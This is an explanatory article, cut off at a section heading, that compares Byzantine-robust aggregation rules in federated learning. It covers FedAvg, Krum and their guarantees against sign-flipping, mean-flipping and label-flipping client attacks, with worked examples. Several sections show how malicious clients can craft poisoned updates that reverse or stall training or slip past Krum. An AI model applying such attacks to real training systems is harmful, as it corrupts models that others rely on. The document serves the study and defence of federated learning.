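# How Byzantine-robust aggregation rules compare under sign-flipping attacks

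## Federated learning and the need for robust aggregation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate *clients*, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central *server*, which merges them into the next version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its usual merging step, a weighted average, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

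Malicious clients can easily corrupt an average of client updates. The server never sees the data, so it cannot check whether a client computed its update honestly, and a malicious client can, for example, send its update with the sign reversed. Byzantine-robust aggregation rules replace the average with a function that should be harder to corrupt. Their robustness varies widely, and some reduce the model's accuracy even when no client is malicious.

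### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server broadcasts the current parameters w, a vector of d numbers. Each participating client starts from w, runs gradient descent on its own data for one or more passes, and obtains new parameters wᵢ. It returns its *update* uᵢ = wᵢ − w, which records how far and in which direction local training moved each parameter. The server combines the n updates it receives into one, adds it to w, and starts the next round.

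The function that turns n updates into one is the *aggregation rule*. McMahan and colleagues called theirs federated averaging, or FedAvg:

w′ = w + p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here pᵢ is client i's share of all the training examples, so if every client has the same amount of data, each pᵢ is 1/n. In some systems the clients send a gradient rather than a change in weights, and the server subtracts it instead of adding it. The aggregation works the same way in both cases, and "update" here means either one.

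Even small models have a large d. The smaller of the two digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained has 199,210 parameters. The ResNet-18 image classifier that *FedReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) used to compare several defences has about 11 million. By comparison, n is often small, because it counts only the clients whose updates reach the server in a given round, and many systems call on only a fraction of their clients each time.

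McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two neural networks that had started from the same parameters produced a network better than either. The result was bad when the two had started from different random parameters. In federated learning, the broadcast at the start of every round guarantees a common start. FedAvg also greatly reduced communication. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, it reached 80% accuracy in 280 rounds, while a version in which clients took a single gradient step per round needed 3,750.

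As a running example, take five honest clients with equal amounts of data and a model with only two parameters, so d = 2. Their updates are

a = (4, 1), b = (5, 2), c = (6, 1), d = (5, 1), e = (5, −1)

In this example, d names a client, but everywhere else it is the number of parameters. FedAvg returns the mean of the five clients' updates, (5, 0.8). The clients agree closely on the first coordinate. On the second, client e's update has the opposite sign to the other four, although e is just as honest.

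### What one bad client can do

McMahan and colleagues mentioned clients that send corrupted updates but left the problem outside the scope of their work. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) addressed it a year later in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. In their model, f of the n clients may be *Byzantine*, meaning they can send any vector. The term comes from an older fault model in distributed computing and is not limited to deliberate attacks. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) also includes hardware and software failures and corrupted local data. Blanchard and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, see every honest update and coordinate with one another. The share of Byzantine clients is δ = f/n, so three attackers among ten clients give δ = 0.3. The server does not know which clients are Byzantine, though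 several rules need an estimate of f.

Suppose a rule multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results, as FedAvg does. Blanchard and colleagues proved in a couple of lines that a single Byzantine client can then dictate the outcome. The client picks the aggregate U that it would like to see, subtracts what everyone else contributes, and divides by its own weight. For a plain average of n updates, that amounts to sending

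n·U − (the sum of the other n − 1 updates)

and the server's average comes out as exactly U.

Suppose a sixth, Byzantine client joins the five above, whose updates add up to (25, 4). To stop training, it needs U = (0, 0), so it sends (−25, −4). To move the model backwards as fast as the honest clients alone would have moved it forwards, it needs U = (−5, −0.8), so it sends 6·(−5, −0.8) − (25, 4) = (−55, −8.8). With n clients in total, the attacker must shift its own update n times as far as it wants to shift the average. Adding honest clients therefore increases the required shift only in proportion to n, and FedAvg does not limit the length of an update.

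To make the average exactly U, an attacker must know the other updates, which a real attacker may not. Without that knowledge, it can still push the average any distance in a direction of its choice by sending a long enough vector. In FedAvg, it can also raise its weight pᵢ by overstating its count of training examples, since malicious clients control the numbers they report about themselves, as Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues note.

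In the same team's experiments on CIFAR-10, a FedAvg model trained without attackers classified 87.34% of the test images correctly. When three of ten clients reversed their updates and tripled the updates' length, accuracy after 60 rounds was 10.00%, the same as random guessing.

Choosing different fixed weights would not help, because the proof applies whenever the attacker's weight is nonzero, and the server can set that weight to zero only if it already knows who the attacker is. An update's influence must therefore depend on its contents. Most robust rules compare the updates with one another, though a few compare them with an update that the server computes from its own trusted data. Comparing updates with one another works best when the honest updates are similar, which depends on the clients' data.

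### Label skew and why honest updates differ

Client data are *IID* (independent and identically distributed) when each client holds a random sample of the full dataset. Each client's update is then a noisy estimate of the update that the full dataset would produce. Real clients' data are rarely IID. The most common form of non-IID data in experiments is *label skew*, where clients hold different mixes of classes.

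The effect of skew on an update is easy to write down. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, split a client's gradient by class:

client's gradient = Σ over classes of (client's share of that class) × (average gradient on that class)

At the start of a round, all clients have the same class gradients and differ only in the share of their data that belongs to each class. A client's gradient therefore differs from the overall gradient by the sum, over all classes, of (its share − the overall share) × (class gradient). The differences in share are close to zero with IID data but larger with skewed data, which makes a client's model drift further from the one pooled training would have produced over several local steps.

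The second coordinate of the running example could arise in this way. Suppose there are two classes, and that training on class A alone would move the second parameter by +2 and training on class B alone would move it by −2. Clients a, c and d have three quarters of their examples in class A, so their value is +1. Client b has only class A examples, so its value is +2. Client e has only a quarter of its examples in class A, so its value is −1. The negative sign correctly reflects client e's data, and the mean of 0.8 is what the pooled data of all five clients would give.

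Here μ is the mean of the honest updates and σ is the *honest spread*, the typical distance of an honest update from μ. For a single coordinate, σ is the standard deviation of the honest values. On the first coordinate of the example, μ is 5 and σ is about 0.63, so an honest value near −5 would be extremely unlikely. On the second, μ is 0.8 and σ is about 0.98. Because the spread exceeds the mean, a negative value does not show that the client sending it is malicious. A rule that discarded e as an outlier would move the second coordinate of the average from 0.8 to 1.25, even with no attacker present.

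Skew also lowers FedAvg's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues measured each client's skew by taking the absolute difference between each class's share of the client's data and its share of all the data, then summing over the ten classes. The sum is 0 for identical mixes and 1.8 for a client with a single class. On CIFAR-10, with ten honest clients, accuracy fell only slightly between 0 and 1.08, from 80.99% to 78.17%, but dropped to 43.96% at 1.8.

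Most experimenters now produce skew with a Dirichlet distribution, where each draw is a set of fractions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew one class mix per client and controlled the skew with a concentration parameter α. As α grows, every client's mix approaches the overall mix, and as α shrinks towards zero, each client ends up with a single class. FedAvg's accuracy changed most when α was small, and it dropped to around 35% in one setting where only five of the hundred clients took part in each round.

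A smaller α means more skew, but the same α can mean different amounts of skew in different papers. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full α. With ten equally common classes, α = 0.5 in that paper corresponds to α = 5 in Hsu and colleagues' method. Another method, which *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) describes and Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues also used, divides each class among the clients separately, so the clients differ in how much data they hold as well as in its mix. In the FedReason runs at α = 0.1, clients took between 12 and 264 training steps per round. In one of these runs, a single client held nearly all the images of one class, so a server that ignored that client would have had almost nothing from which to learn the class.

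*Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* describes α = 0.5 as severe, while Makris, Dousis and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies*, describe it as moderate. Makris and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of all seven aggregation strategies they tried on each of three image datasets, even with no attackers.

### Measuring accuracy

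Test accuracy is the percentage of unseen examples that the model classifies correctly. *Clean accuracy* is the test accuracy a rule reaches when no client attacks, and *accuracy under attack* is its test accuracy when Byzantine clients are present. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a model that guesses is right 10% of the time. A score of 10% therefore means that the model has learned nothing or that an attack has wiped out what it learned. This *chance level* applies only to balanced classes. If 95% of bank transactions are legitimate, a useless model that labels everything legitimate scores 95%. For this reason, *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which includes experiments on imbalanced data, emphasises a separate score for the rare class.

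Papers use "clean accuracy" inconsistently. In research on backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in the model, it often means accuracy on test images without the trigger, even though the attackers are active throughout. *LiBRA* (2026) reports clean accuracy in this sense alongside the attack's success rate, and *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) has a table of clean accuracy under five attacks, including sign flipping.

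A rule's accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without its clean accuracy. In the experiment that reduced FedAvg to chance, Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues also tested the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each parameter, and Krum, which keeps one client's update and discards the rest. Their accuracies under attack were similar, at 57.17% for the median and 51.82% for Krum, but the median had fallen nearly 28 points from its clean accuracy of 84.94%, while Krum had fallen about one point from 52.95%. Krum's drop was far smaller than the variation between two runs. Its main weakness was its clean accuracy, which was 34 points below FedAvg's.

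Studies also differ in when they measure accuracy. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues report accuracy after the last round. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, rank defences by accuracy averaged over all T rounds, (1/T) Σ Acc(t), which includes the early rounds when the model has had little training. González and colleagues take the highest accuracy reached at any point under each attack and report the lowest of these figures across attacks.

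These choices can reverse a ranking. For example, one run might climb steadily from 10% to 80% over a hundred rounds, while another stays at 70% for sixty rounds and then collapses to 10% for the other forty. Their average accuracies are 45% and 46%, so the run that collapsed ranks slightly higher. Their best accuracies, 80% and 70%, barely reflect the collapse either. Final accuracy does reflect it, but misses temporary drops. In the FedReason experiments, a variant of FedAvg with server momentum fell to between 11% and 20% around rounds 20 to 25, recovered by round 30, and finished level with plain FedAvg or close to it. The last round can also be unusually good or bad, particularly under strong skew, where accuracy swings from one round to the next.

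## The sign-flipping attack and its variants

In a sign-flipping attack, a malicious client multiplies an honest update by −s and sends the result to the server. The *scale factor* s is a positive number that the attacker chooses. The malicious update points in the opposite direction from the honest one and is s times as long. Some attackers reverse the update from their own data, while others reverse the average of the honest clients' updates. Researchers use the name for both, and for a few attacks that work quite differently.

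### Effect on FedAvg

Suppose that f of n equally weighted clients attack, and that each of them reverses the honest mean μ. The honest updates add up to (n − f)μ and the attackers contribute −f·s·μ, so the server's average is

((n − f)μ − f·s·μ) / n = (1 − δ(1 + s))·μ

The attack multiplies the honest mean by 1 − δ(1 + s). This factor is 1 with no attackers, zero when s = (n − f)/f, and negative for larger s. With three attackers among ten clients, the threshold is 7/3, or about 2.33. At s = 3 the factor is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so the model moves backwards a fifth as fast as the honest clients alone would move it forwards. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues used the same share of attackers and the same scale in the experiment that reduced FedAvg to chance. A single attacker among six clients needs s = 5 to stop training, which matches the (−25, −4) in the earlier example.

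For a given s, the average reverses direction once the attackers' share exceeds 1/(1 + s). At s = 1 that share is one half, so a minority that sends the negated honest mean without scaling it up cannot reverse FedAvg's average. If three clients in ten attack this way, the average is 0.4 times the honest mean, which has the same effect on that round as cutting the server's step by 60%. If the server weights clients by their amount of data, δ is the attackers' share of the total weight.

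Two attackers now join the five honest clients of the running example, so n = 7 and the threshold is 2.5. Each attacker computes (5, 1) from its own data, the same update as client d, and sends −s(5, 1).

| s | Each attacker sends | FedAvg returns |
|---|---|---|
| No attackers | – | (5, 0.8) |
| 1 | (−5, −1) | (2.14, 0.29) |
| 3 | (−15, −3) | (−0.71, −0.29) |

The second coordinate already reverses at s = 2, because the attackers' value of 1 is slightly larger than the honest mean of 0.8. With label skew, the differences can be much larger. At s = 1, an attacker with client e's data would reverse (5, −1) and send (−5, 1), pushing the model's second coordinate in the same direction as most honest clients do. The formula is therefore exact only when the reversed updates average to μ.

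### Own-update flipping and mean flipping

*RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) gave an early definition under the name "sign-flipping attacks", in which each Byzantine client computes its true message and multiplies it by a negative constant. Its experiments trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 20 clients and s = 4. Plain averaging failed with four attackers and with eight. Under the formula, the factor is exactly zero with four attackers, so the honest signal cancels and mostly random noise remains. With eight, the factor is −1, so the model moves backwards at full speed.

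This is *own-update flipping*. The attacker needs only the current model and its own data, which every client has. *TinyGuard* (2026) explicitly assumes that attackers may coordinate but know nothing of the honest clients' local computations. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) calls the same attack "inverse gradient". Because each attacker starts from different data, the malicious updates differ from one another about s times as much as honest ones do.

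In *mean flipping*, all the attackers send the same vector, −s times the mean of the honest updates. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduced it as *inner-product manipulation* (IPM). The paper starts from a gap in the existing guarantees. Most of them limited the distance between a rule's output and the true gradient, but for the loss to fall, their inner product must be positive. As the model converges, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the honest updates still vary, so an output can lie close to the gradient and still point the wrong way. For instance, an error of 1 on a coordinate whose true value is 5 leaves the sign intact, but the same error on a value of 0.8 can produce −0.2.

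Xie and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, including 11 attackers for Krum and 12 for the coordinate-wise median. Krum, which can select one of the attackers' identical vectors, failed at small values of s and at s = 1, but withstood a large enough s. The median failed at both s = 0.1 and s = 10. FedAvg would have coped better with the smallest of these attacks, since its factor with 11 attackers and s = 0.1 is 0.52, and it would still have moved forwards at about half speed.

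In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a similar attack, in which the attackers sent the negative of the gradient, scaled up by a large factor. Krum withstood the attack, but Xie and colleagues attributed this to the large scaling.

To flip the mean exactly, attackers need the honest clients' updates from the current round, which Xie and colleagues assumed they could see. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that such an attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the server's deadline. In their own framework, malicious clients share updates only with each other. Such clients can still estimate μ by averaging the updates they would have sent honestly. With IID data, the estimate's error is roughly σ/√f, but under label skew the attackers' classes may not be representative.

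These attacks are easy to misread because notation and names vary between papers. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes the mean-flipping vector as (1 − ζ)μ and sets ζ = 1.1, which corresponds to s = 0.1. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the same form with γ in place of ζ, and lists −μ as a separate attack called "BitFlip", although it is the special case γ = 2. In *FedGuard* (2025), a "bit-flip" attacker flips bits in the stored parameters. Depending on the bit, this may reverse a parameter's sign, barely alter its value, or change its size by many orders of magnitude.

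### Reversing weights, random signs and single coordinates

*FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) defines sign flipping as switching the sign of the model's *weights*. A client that has trained w into w + u sends −(w + u). Since the server started from w, this amounts to an update of −2w − u, which is mostly the old model rather than anything learned in the round.

Suppose the current model is w = (20, −10) and the client's honest update is (5, 1), so its trained model is (25, −9). Flipping the update sends (−5, −1). Flipping the weights sends the model (−25, 9), which is an update of (−45, 19). The second update is far longer, and its second coordinate has the same sign as the honest one. If all clients' trained models are similar, averaging the submitted models gives (1 − 2δ)(w + μ), so the attack shrinks the whole model. With eight attackers in 20, which is within the range that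 Otmani and colleagues tested, one round would reduce every weight to a fifth of its proper value. They point out that flipping the weights escapes some defences because it leaves their size unchanged, but the change would be very large if the server compared updates instead.

Both attacks can occur in one experiment. Li and colleagues had clients send gradients when testing the competing rules and local models when testing RSA, their own defence, and the attackers flipped the sign of whichever one was sent.

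Park and Lee (2024), in *SignSGD with Federated Defense*, studied a system in which clients send only the sign of each coordinate, so the scale factor has no meaning. They distinguish *sign inversion*, which reverses every sign, from a *stochastic sign flip*, which reverses each sign independently with probability r. Suppose an honest client's sign is wrong with probability p because it sees only part of the data. After the stochastic flip, the probability of a wrong sign is

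p + r(1 − 2p)

With p = 0.2, the probability that an attacker's sign is wrong is 0.35 at r = 0.25, 0.5 at r = 0.5 and 0.8 at r = 1, which is full inversion. An attacker with r = 0.5 therefore sends pure noise, and one with a smaller r still helps training a little. An attacker's signs are wrong more often than right only when r is above 0.5. Park and Lee's attackers have no access to honest clients' data.

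Chen and colleagues list "SignFlip", which changes the signs of coordinates, and "UpdateFlip", which reverses the whole update, as separate attacks. Changing the sign of every coordinate reverses the whole update, so the two can differ only if the attacker also rescales the update or leaves some coordinates unchanged. A partial flip can be almost harmless or almost a full reversal, depending on which coordinates it changes. For example, flipping only the second coordinate of (5, 1) gives (5, −1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the original (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). Flipping only the first gives (−5, 1), with a similarity of −0.92.

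### Label flipping and "A Little Is Enough"

Label flipping is a different attack from sign flipping, despite the similar name. The attacker changes the labels of its training examples, trains as usual and sends the resulting update unaltered. A common version, used in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), changes label c to C − c − 1, where C is the number of classes, so in digit recognition a 0 becomes a 9. The attacker needs no information about other clients.

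With two classes, label flipping acts on a single example like sign flipping. Suppose a logistic classifier assigns probability p to the correct class of an example x. Up to a sign that depends on the class, the gradient is −(1 − p)x with the correct label and p·x with the wrong one. This matches sign flipping with s = p/(1 − p), which is 1 when p = 0.5 and 9 when p = 0.9. Since p varies between examples, the full update is not a multiple of the honest one, and the resemblance weakens further with ten classes and several local steps.

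The length of such an update therefore depends on how much the model has already learned. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, a 2026 paper on predicting engine failures, describes label-flipped updates as entirely normal in length. Its attackers flip only a fault label and don't change a second training target, the engine's remaining life. This should help keep the length normal.

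Xie and colleagues think label flipping is also weaker because, on a given coordinate, its updates probably fall on both sides of the honest values. An effective attack on the median instead puts all the malicious values on one side, opposite the honest mean. They gave this as the likely reason the median had survived an earlier label-flipping test.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) uses small shifts instead of long reversed vectors. The attackers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each coordinate and shift the mean by z standard deviations, usually written μ − zσ. They choose z so that enough honest clients are likely to lie further out to form a majority with the attackers. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, for example, they need two such honest clients to reach a majority of 26. In a normal distribution, 96% of values lie above about μ − 1.75σ, so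 z = 1.75.

In the running example, z = 1 gives a malicious update of (4.37, −0.18). The first coordinate looks honest. The second is slightly negative because σ exceeds μ there, but honest client e's value of −1 is further from the mean. With two such attackers, FedAvg returns (4.82, 0.52), which is much closer to the honest mean of (5, 0.8) than the (2.14, 0.29) produced by sign flipping at s = 1. The damage comes from repeating the same small push every round. Baruch and colleagues reported that 20% of clients were enough to degrade a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%. If the data are IID and the attackers control a representative group of clients, they can estimate μ and σ using only their own updates.

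### Why sign flipping is often a weak test

Tripathi and colleagues call sign flipping "a baseline, not a sophisticated attack". In its usual form, the attacker fixes s in advance, regardless of the aggregation rule. At s = 1, a minority can only slow FedAvg down, but at a large s the update's length reveals the attack. The aircraft-engine experiments include a "loud" attack at s = 10 and a "stealthy" one at s = 2, which a simple check on length might miss. A server can reduce the effective s to about 1 by clipping every update to a typical honest length. When honest updates agree closely, a flipped update's direction also helps identify it, though less reliably under label skew.

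The attack is weaker still when few clients are malicious. Chen and colleagues consider 1% to 10% a realistic share. Reversing FedAvg would require s above 99 at 1% and above 9 at 10%. Random client selection also interrupts the attack. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten each round, about a third of rounds include no attacker. Chen and colleagues also argue that a practical attacker would avoid scaling its update because the resulting loss of accuracy would be noticeable. That objection fits backdoor attacks, which depend on the model continuing to work, better than sign flipping, whose purpose is to lower accuracy.

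The label "weak" may not apply to every form of sign flipping. Otmani and colleagues found sign flipping the most damaging of the three attacks they tried, but their version reversed the model's weights. Mean flipping at a well-chosen scale broke both rules that Xie and colleagues attacked, but it used nearly half the clients and knowledge of the honest updates. Because own-update flipping at a modest s is weaker than either of these attacks, a rule that fails against it has a serious weakness, and a rule that withstands it may still fail against the stronger two.

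### Comparing scores across papers

A phrase such as "accuracy under 30% sign flipping" does not specify which attack was used. The table applies the FedAvg formula to scale factors from several papers. Its last column uses 30% attackers in every row, whatever share the original experiment used.

| Source | s | Share of attackers that stops FedAvg | Factor with 3 attackers in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
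| *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (mean flipping) | 0.1 | 91% | 0.67 |
| Aircraft-engine paper, "stealthy" | 2 | 33% | 0.1 |
| Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues | 3 | 25% | −0.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 4 | 20% | −0.5 |
| Aircraft-engine paper, "loud" | 10 | 9% | −2.3 |

*OptiGradTrust* (2025) uses s = 1, which would put it between the first two rows, with a factor of 0.4. Tripathi and colleagues give a general form with an adjustable scale and a specific form with s = 1. A defence that scores 80% at s = 1 has therefore not necessarily outperformed one that scores 70% at s = 4. A larger s is not always harder to defend against, since Krum withstood the large reversed updates but failed against the small ones.

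The timing of an attack also affects the final accuracy. Xie and colleagues let the model train before they started the attack. If an attack only stops the model from improving, a model that has already trained keeps most of its accuracy, while one attacked from the first round stays near chance. In one scenario in *Learnable Aggregation Weights*, half of the malicious clients send the reversed gradient in the second round only, and the other half send random parameters in the fifth.

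A fair ranking requires testing every rule with the same attack variant, value of s, attacker share, timing and data. Chen and colleagues warn that inconsistent set-ups can reverse conclusions about which attacks and defences matter. They don't specify the scaling coefficients for their SignFlip and UpdateFlip attacks, so those attacks can't be placed in the table.

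## Choosing updates by distance: Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Krum selects the update whose neighbours are closest and discards the rest. Multi-Krum averages several such updates, and Bulyan adds a check on every coordinate. All three rely on honest updates being close together, so how they treat a reversed update depends on the honest spread σ and on whether the attackers' updates are also close together.

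### Krum's score

For each update uᵢ, the server computes the squared distance to every other update and adds up the n − f − 2 smallest:

score(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates uⱼ nearest to uᵢ

Krum returns the update with the lowest score. The rule requires n > 2f + 2, so ten clients allow at most three attackers. The server also has to supply f, so *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) classes Krum as an "informed" defence.

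Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding attackers can exploit a simpler rule that scores each update by its total squared distance to all the others. Suppose one of the two attackers in the running example sends (−85, −10) and the other sends (−10, −1). The mean of all seven updates is then (−10, −1). No point has a smaller total squared distance to the seven updates than their mean, so the server would choose the second attacker's update. Krum ignores the most distant updates, so sending (−85, −10) no longer helps the attackers. With f = 2, the update (−10, −1) scores 654, while client d's update scores 3.

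The table shows Krum applied to the sign-flipping attack from the previous section, with two attackers at s = 1. Each score is the sum of three squared distances because n − f − 2 = 3.

| Client | Update | Three smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (4, 1) | 1, 2, 4 | 7 |
| b | (5, 2) | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| c | (6, 1) | 1, 2, 4 | 7 |
| d | (5, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| e | (5, −1) | 4, 5, 5 | 14 |
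| Each attacker | (−5, −1) | 0, 85, 100 | 185 |

Krum returns d's update, (5, 1), which is close to the honest mean of (5, 0.8), whereas FedAvg returned (2.14, 0.29). Each attacker's score includes the other attacker, at distance zero, and two honest neighbours, which are far away. At s = 3 the attackers' score rises to 781.

Yue and colleagues count Krum among the defences that assume attackers change the size of their updates. But in this example the malicious updates have the same length as d's, and Krum rejects them because of their direction. Krum makes the same choice whether clients send updates or whole models, because all clients start from the same w and subtracting it leaves every distance unchanged. An attacker who flips the sign of the model's weights is about 2‖w + μ‖ from the honest clients, which is usually far enough for Krum to reject it easily.

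### What the guarantees require

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points, on average, in the same general direction as the true gradient if the honest updates are precise enough. They assumed that the honest updates are independent and have the true gradient as their common mean, as with IID data. With μ standing for that mean and σ² for an honest update's expected squared distance from it, the condition is η·σ < ‖μ‖, where

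η = √( 2 · ( n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

The proof is hardest when Krum selects a Byzantine update. That update's score cannot exceed any honest client's score, and at least n − 2f − 2 of its neighbours are honest, so a low score keeps it close to them. An honest client's own score may include distances to Byzantine updates, but f + 1 updates lie outside its neighbours, and at least one of these must be honest. Every Byzantine neighbour is therefore at least as close as that honest update. This allowed Blanchard and colleagues to bound the error using only distances between honest updates.

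The condition is strict, since for n = 10 and f = 3, η is about 9.1 and σ must be below 0.11‖μ‖. If σ starts equal to ‖μ‖, the clients need batches about 83 times as large to meet it, because sampling noise falls only with the square root of the batch size. Larger batches do not remove the differences between clients that label skew causes. The condition also becomes harder to meet as training converges and the gradient shrinks. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proved only that training reaches an "almost flat" region, where the gradient's length is at most ησ.

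*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) estimated the ratio of variance to gradient length over the first 100 training steps, for several batch sizes, and compared it with the limit that Multi-Krum requires. This limit tightens as f grows.

*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) stresses that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum can still work when it fails. In the running example, σ is 1.17, and η is 7.3 for n = 7 and f = 2. The product ησ is 8.6, well above the ‖μ‖ of 5.06, yet Krum returns a good update.

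Later guarantees are less demanding. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proved that, whatever the attackers send, the squared distance between Krum's output and the honest average is at most κ times the honest updates' variance, with

κ = 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

That proof covers a slightly altered Krum, which leaves out the f farthest updates rather than f + 1 and so works for any f below n/2. With n = 10 and f = 3, κ is 10.5. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) reduced it to 10.2 in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. An error shorter than the honest average cannot reverse the average's direction, so this κ rules out a reversal while σ is below about 0.31‖μ‖. The distance bound does not assume IID data, but label skew weakens it by increasing σ.

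### When mean flipping defeats Krum

The guarantees cover every possible attack, so they don't show where sign flipping begins to work. Expected distances give a direct estimate, here for n = 10 and f = 3 with all three attackers sending −sμ. Each score then adds five squared distances.

Each attacker's two nearest neighbours are the other attackers, at distance zero. Its other three neighbours are honest. An honest update is μ plus noise with expected squared length σ², so its expected squared distance from −sμ is (1 + s)²‖μ‖² + σ². Two honest updates have independent noise and lie an expected squared distance of 2σ² apart. The scores are therefore approximately

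attacker: 3 · [(1 + s)²‖μ‖² + σ²]

honest client: 5 · 2σ² = 10σ²

Krum picks an attacker when the first score is lower, which happens when

(1 + s)²‖μ‖² < (7/3)·σ²

The value that σ must exceed for the attackers to win is 0.72‖μ‖ at s = 0.1, 1.31‖μ‖ at s = 1 and 2.62‖μ‖ at s = 3. A smaller s makes the attack easier because the malicious vector lies closer to the honest updates.

For other numbers of clients, the factor 7/3 becomes (n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1). It rises with the number of attackers because each extra attacker gives the other attackers another neighbour at distance zero and removes one distance from the score, so an attacker's score includes two fewer honest neighbours. The table gives the results for ten clients.

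| f | Blanchard's condition holds when σ/‖μ‖ is below | Attack at s = 0.1 wins above | Attack at s = 1 wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 1.31 |

This estimate assumes that noise is independent across honest clients and has the same spread for each, and that every score is close to its expected value. Krum takes the lowest of the seven honest scores, and each score uses only the client's nearest neighbours, so the lowest can be well below 10σ². The estimate should be good when a model has many parameters and the noise is spread evenly over them, because distances then vary little. It is worse when a few directions contain most of the noise, or when label skew makes some clients much more distant than others. Attackers close enough to be among an honest client's neighbours also lower that client's score, but the attackers'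 own scores remain lower.

Suppose that in a later round of the running example the first parameter has converged, so the honest values on it are 5 lower while the spread is unchanged. The honest updates are now (−1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their mean is (0, 0.8). Client d still scores 3. If both attackers send −0.5μ, or (0, −0.4), each scores 2.32, so Krum selects one of them and moves the model backwards. At s = 1, the formula predicts that Krum will again select an attacker, but the attackers score 3.28, slightly higher than d's 3, because d lies unusually close to the centre of the honest group.

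Xie and colleagues proved a stricter result for n − 2f = 3, the case with the most attackers Krum allows. Their theorem holds even if every honest update lies within ‖μ‖ of the honest mean, but it requires more than 2(s + 2)²/s² + 2 honest clients, which is 20 at s = 1 and 884 at s = 0.1. Their CIFAR-10 experiment had only 14 honest clients, too few for the theorem to apply at either scale, yet Krum still failed. The estimate from expected distances helps explain why. With 25 clients and 11 attackers, the factor is 11, so the attack needs σ above 0.60‖μ‖ at s = 1 and 0.33‖μ‖ at s = 0.1.

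An attacker can also search for the most damaging vector that Krum will accept. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) treats this as an optimisation problem in which the attackers try to push the model as far as possible against the direction it would move without an attack. Their attack raised the error rate of a Krum-trained digit classifier from 0.11 to 0.75.

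### Why own-update flipping usually fails

Attackers who reverse their own updates lose the advantage of sending identical vectors. Each sends −s(μ + its own noise), which gives these expected squared distances:

| Pair of updates | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|
| Two honest clients | 2σ² |
| Two attackers | 2s²σ² |
| An attacker and an honest client | (1 + s)²‖μ‖² + (1 + s²)σ² |

When s is at least 1, two attackers are at least as far apart as two honest clients, and an attacker is strictly farther than that from any honest client. Each attacker's score includes its distances to at least n − 2f − 1 honest clients, which is at least two under Krum's condition. An attacker's expected score is therefore higher than an honest client's at any level of noise, so Krum rejects it in expectation. This relies on the same assumptions of independent noise and scores near their expected values.

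The margin depends on s. With three attackers among ten clients at s = 1, an attacker's score is 10σ² + 12‖μ‖², compared with 10σ² for an honest client. As ‖μ‖ shrinks relative to σ, the two scores become nearly equal, and Krum sometimes chooses an attacker by chance. At s = 3, an attacker's score is at least 50σ², five times the honest score. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tested own-update flipping at s = 3 with three attackers in ten, and it lowered Krum's accuracy by only about one point.

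Below s = 1 the argument no longer holds, because shrinking the attackers' updates brings them closer to each other than honest updates are. At s = 0.5, with the same ten clients, the rule selects attackers' updates once σ exceeds about 1.13‖μ‖, and the model then moves backwards in small steps.

### The price of keeping one update

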